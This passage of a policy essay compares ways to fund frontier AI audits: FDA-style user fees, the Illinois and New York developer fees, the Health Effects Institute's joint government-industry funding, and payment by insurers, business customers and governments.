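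Industry also has regular opportunities to influence the FDA. User fees supplied over 70% of its budget for human drugs in the 2025 financial year, and Congress must renew them every five years. Before each renewal, the agency and the drug industry negotiate in private over how to use the money. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) studied the separate public meetings. In the most recent completed round, 45 of the 54 attendees it checked had ties to the pharmaceutical industry.

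*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites earlier work suggesting that repeated negotiations have increased industry influence and lowered scientific standards. This is a serious concern for AI, because six companies would find it much easier than drug companies do to agree on a negotiating position. A levy without an expiry date would give them fewer opportunities to ask for concessions.

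### State fees for AI developers

Levi and colleagues report that Illinois will charge large frontier developers for the cost of running its AI safety law. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its fee before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Each developer pays a "pro rata" share of the year's expected cost. According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, developers also share any deficit from earlier years, so the agency can recover the shortfall if it underestimates its costs.

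New York has adopted a similar charge. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's Department of Financial Services will bill large frontier developers for the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's law has no such charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

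Neither state's fee clause specifies how to calculate a pro rata share. Officials might divide the cost equally or use revenue, and the illustrative table shows how much that choice can matter. These fees also don't pay for audits. Illinois developers must hire their own auditors, and New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement before finishing the law. Still, the two states have established that states can make developers pay for their own oversight, and a later law could use the same billing system for audits.

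### Half from government, half from carmakers

The Health Effects Institute is a better model for shared research. This Boston nonprofit has studied air pollution since 1980, traditionally with about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from the motor industry. Joint funding gave both carmakers and environmental groups a reason to take the results seriously. Carmakers had been suspicious of research that only their regulator paid for, and environmental groups of research that only the industry paid for.

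Sponsors can suggest topics, but a committee of independent scientists chooses the studies and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes its findings whether or not they suit the sponsors, and it does not make policy recommendations.

Its most famous test came after two large studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The EPA used the studies to justify stricter limits in 1997, and industry groups demanded the underlying data, which included confidential health records. The original researchers gave access to a team chosen by the institute and led by the statistician Daniel Krewski. In 2000, the team largely confirmed the results, although many in industry had hoped it would not. AI developers and their critics could use a similar body when they disagree about evidence too sensitive to publish.

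The institute's research has also contained mistakes, but joint funding didn't stop researchers from admitting one in 2002. The researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, discovered that a default setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the effect of particles on daily deaths. The estimated increase in deaths for every 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre fell from 0.41% to 0.27%, and the institute published the corrected analysis.

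This design suits evaluation infrastructure and open-ended research better than audits, because such work, like a study of air pollution, doesn't pass or fail a particular company. Its weaknesses are that either side can cut the budget in half by leaving, and that both may prefer to avoid some questions, such as whether the government has been too lenient with the industry.

### Insurers, customers and governments

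Other payers would bring money from outside the developers, but each has a limited interest in the results.

| Payer | What it wants to know | What it has little reason to pay to learn | Is it buying now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | How likely a claim is, and how large | Harm that the policy doesn't cover | Few signs of it for frontier audits |
| Business customer | Whether the model is reliable and secure for its own work | Dangers to people outside the business | Yes for product tests, rarely for audits |
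| Government | Threats to national security and the public | Faults in its own policies or use of AI | Yes |

Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural buyers of audits because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive is weaker for disasters whose losses exceed the policy limit. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance each year and would cost the public $10 billion, while the developer's policy covers only $50 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year for the public but $500,000 for the insurer. A $4 million audit that halved the risk would save the public an expected $50 million and the insurer only $250,000. The insurer would need to cover at least $800 million of the loss before the audit paid for itself.

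Laws requiring more insurance would help, as would clearer rules on who must pay for harm caused by AI. Insurers may still be reluctant to cover AI, because one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks, and urge quick decisions on those requests. Insurers that can exclude a risk have little reason to pay anyone to measure it.

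Business customers often test a model before they adopt it, usually through the public product. A bank might check whether the model gives accurate answers and protects its data. It has much less reason to investigate whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon, or what the developer's own agents do inside the company. Customers also have a worse free-riding problem than developers, because thousands could benefit from an audit that one customer bought.

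The simplest way for customers to pay is probably through higher prices. A $4 million audit of OpenAI would add about eight cents to every $1,000 of its sales. Large customers could also refuse to buy without an audit, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments do this, especially when buying for health and defence. A purchasing rule should also cover who chooses the auditor, because a developer that chooses its own could meet the rule with the most lenient report available.

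Governments are already major buyers. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. At recent exchange rates, that budget is about $88 million, enough to cover 22 illustrative audits, although the institute must also fund research and its own testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has far fewer resources.

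A government can pay for work that no company would buy, and it doesn't depend on developers' fees. It may also have intelligence about attackers that a private evaluator lacks. But ministers trying to attract AI companies may not welcome a finding that slows those companies down, and a new government can change the budget or the priorities. Governments also rarely publish much about their tests. The UK institute releases more than most, but the public will probably never see some of the findings that matter most for national security.
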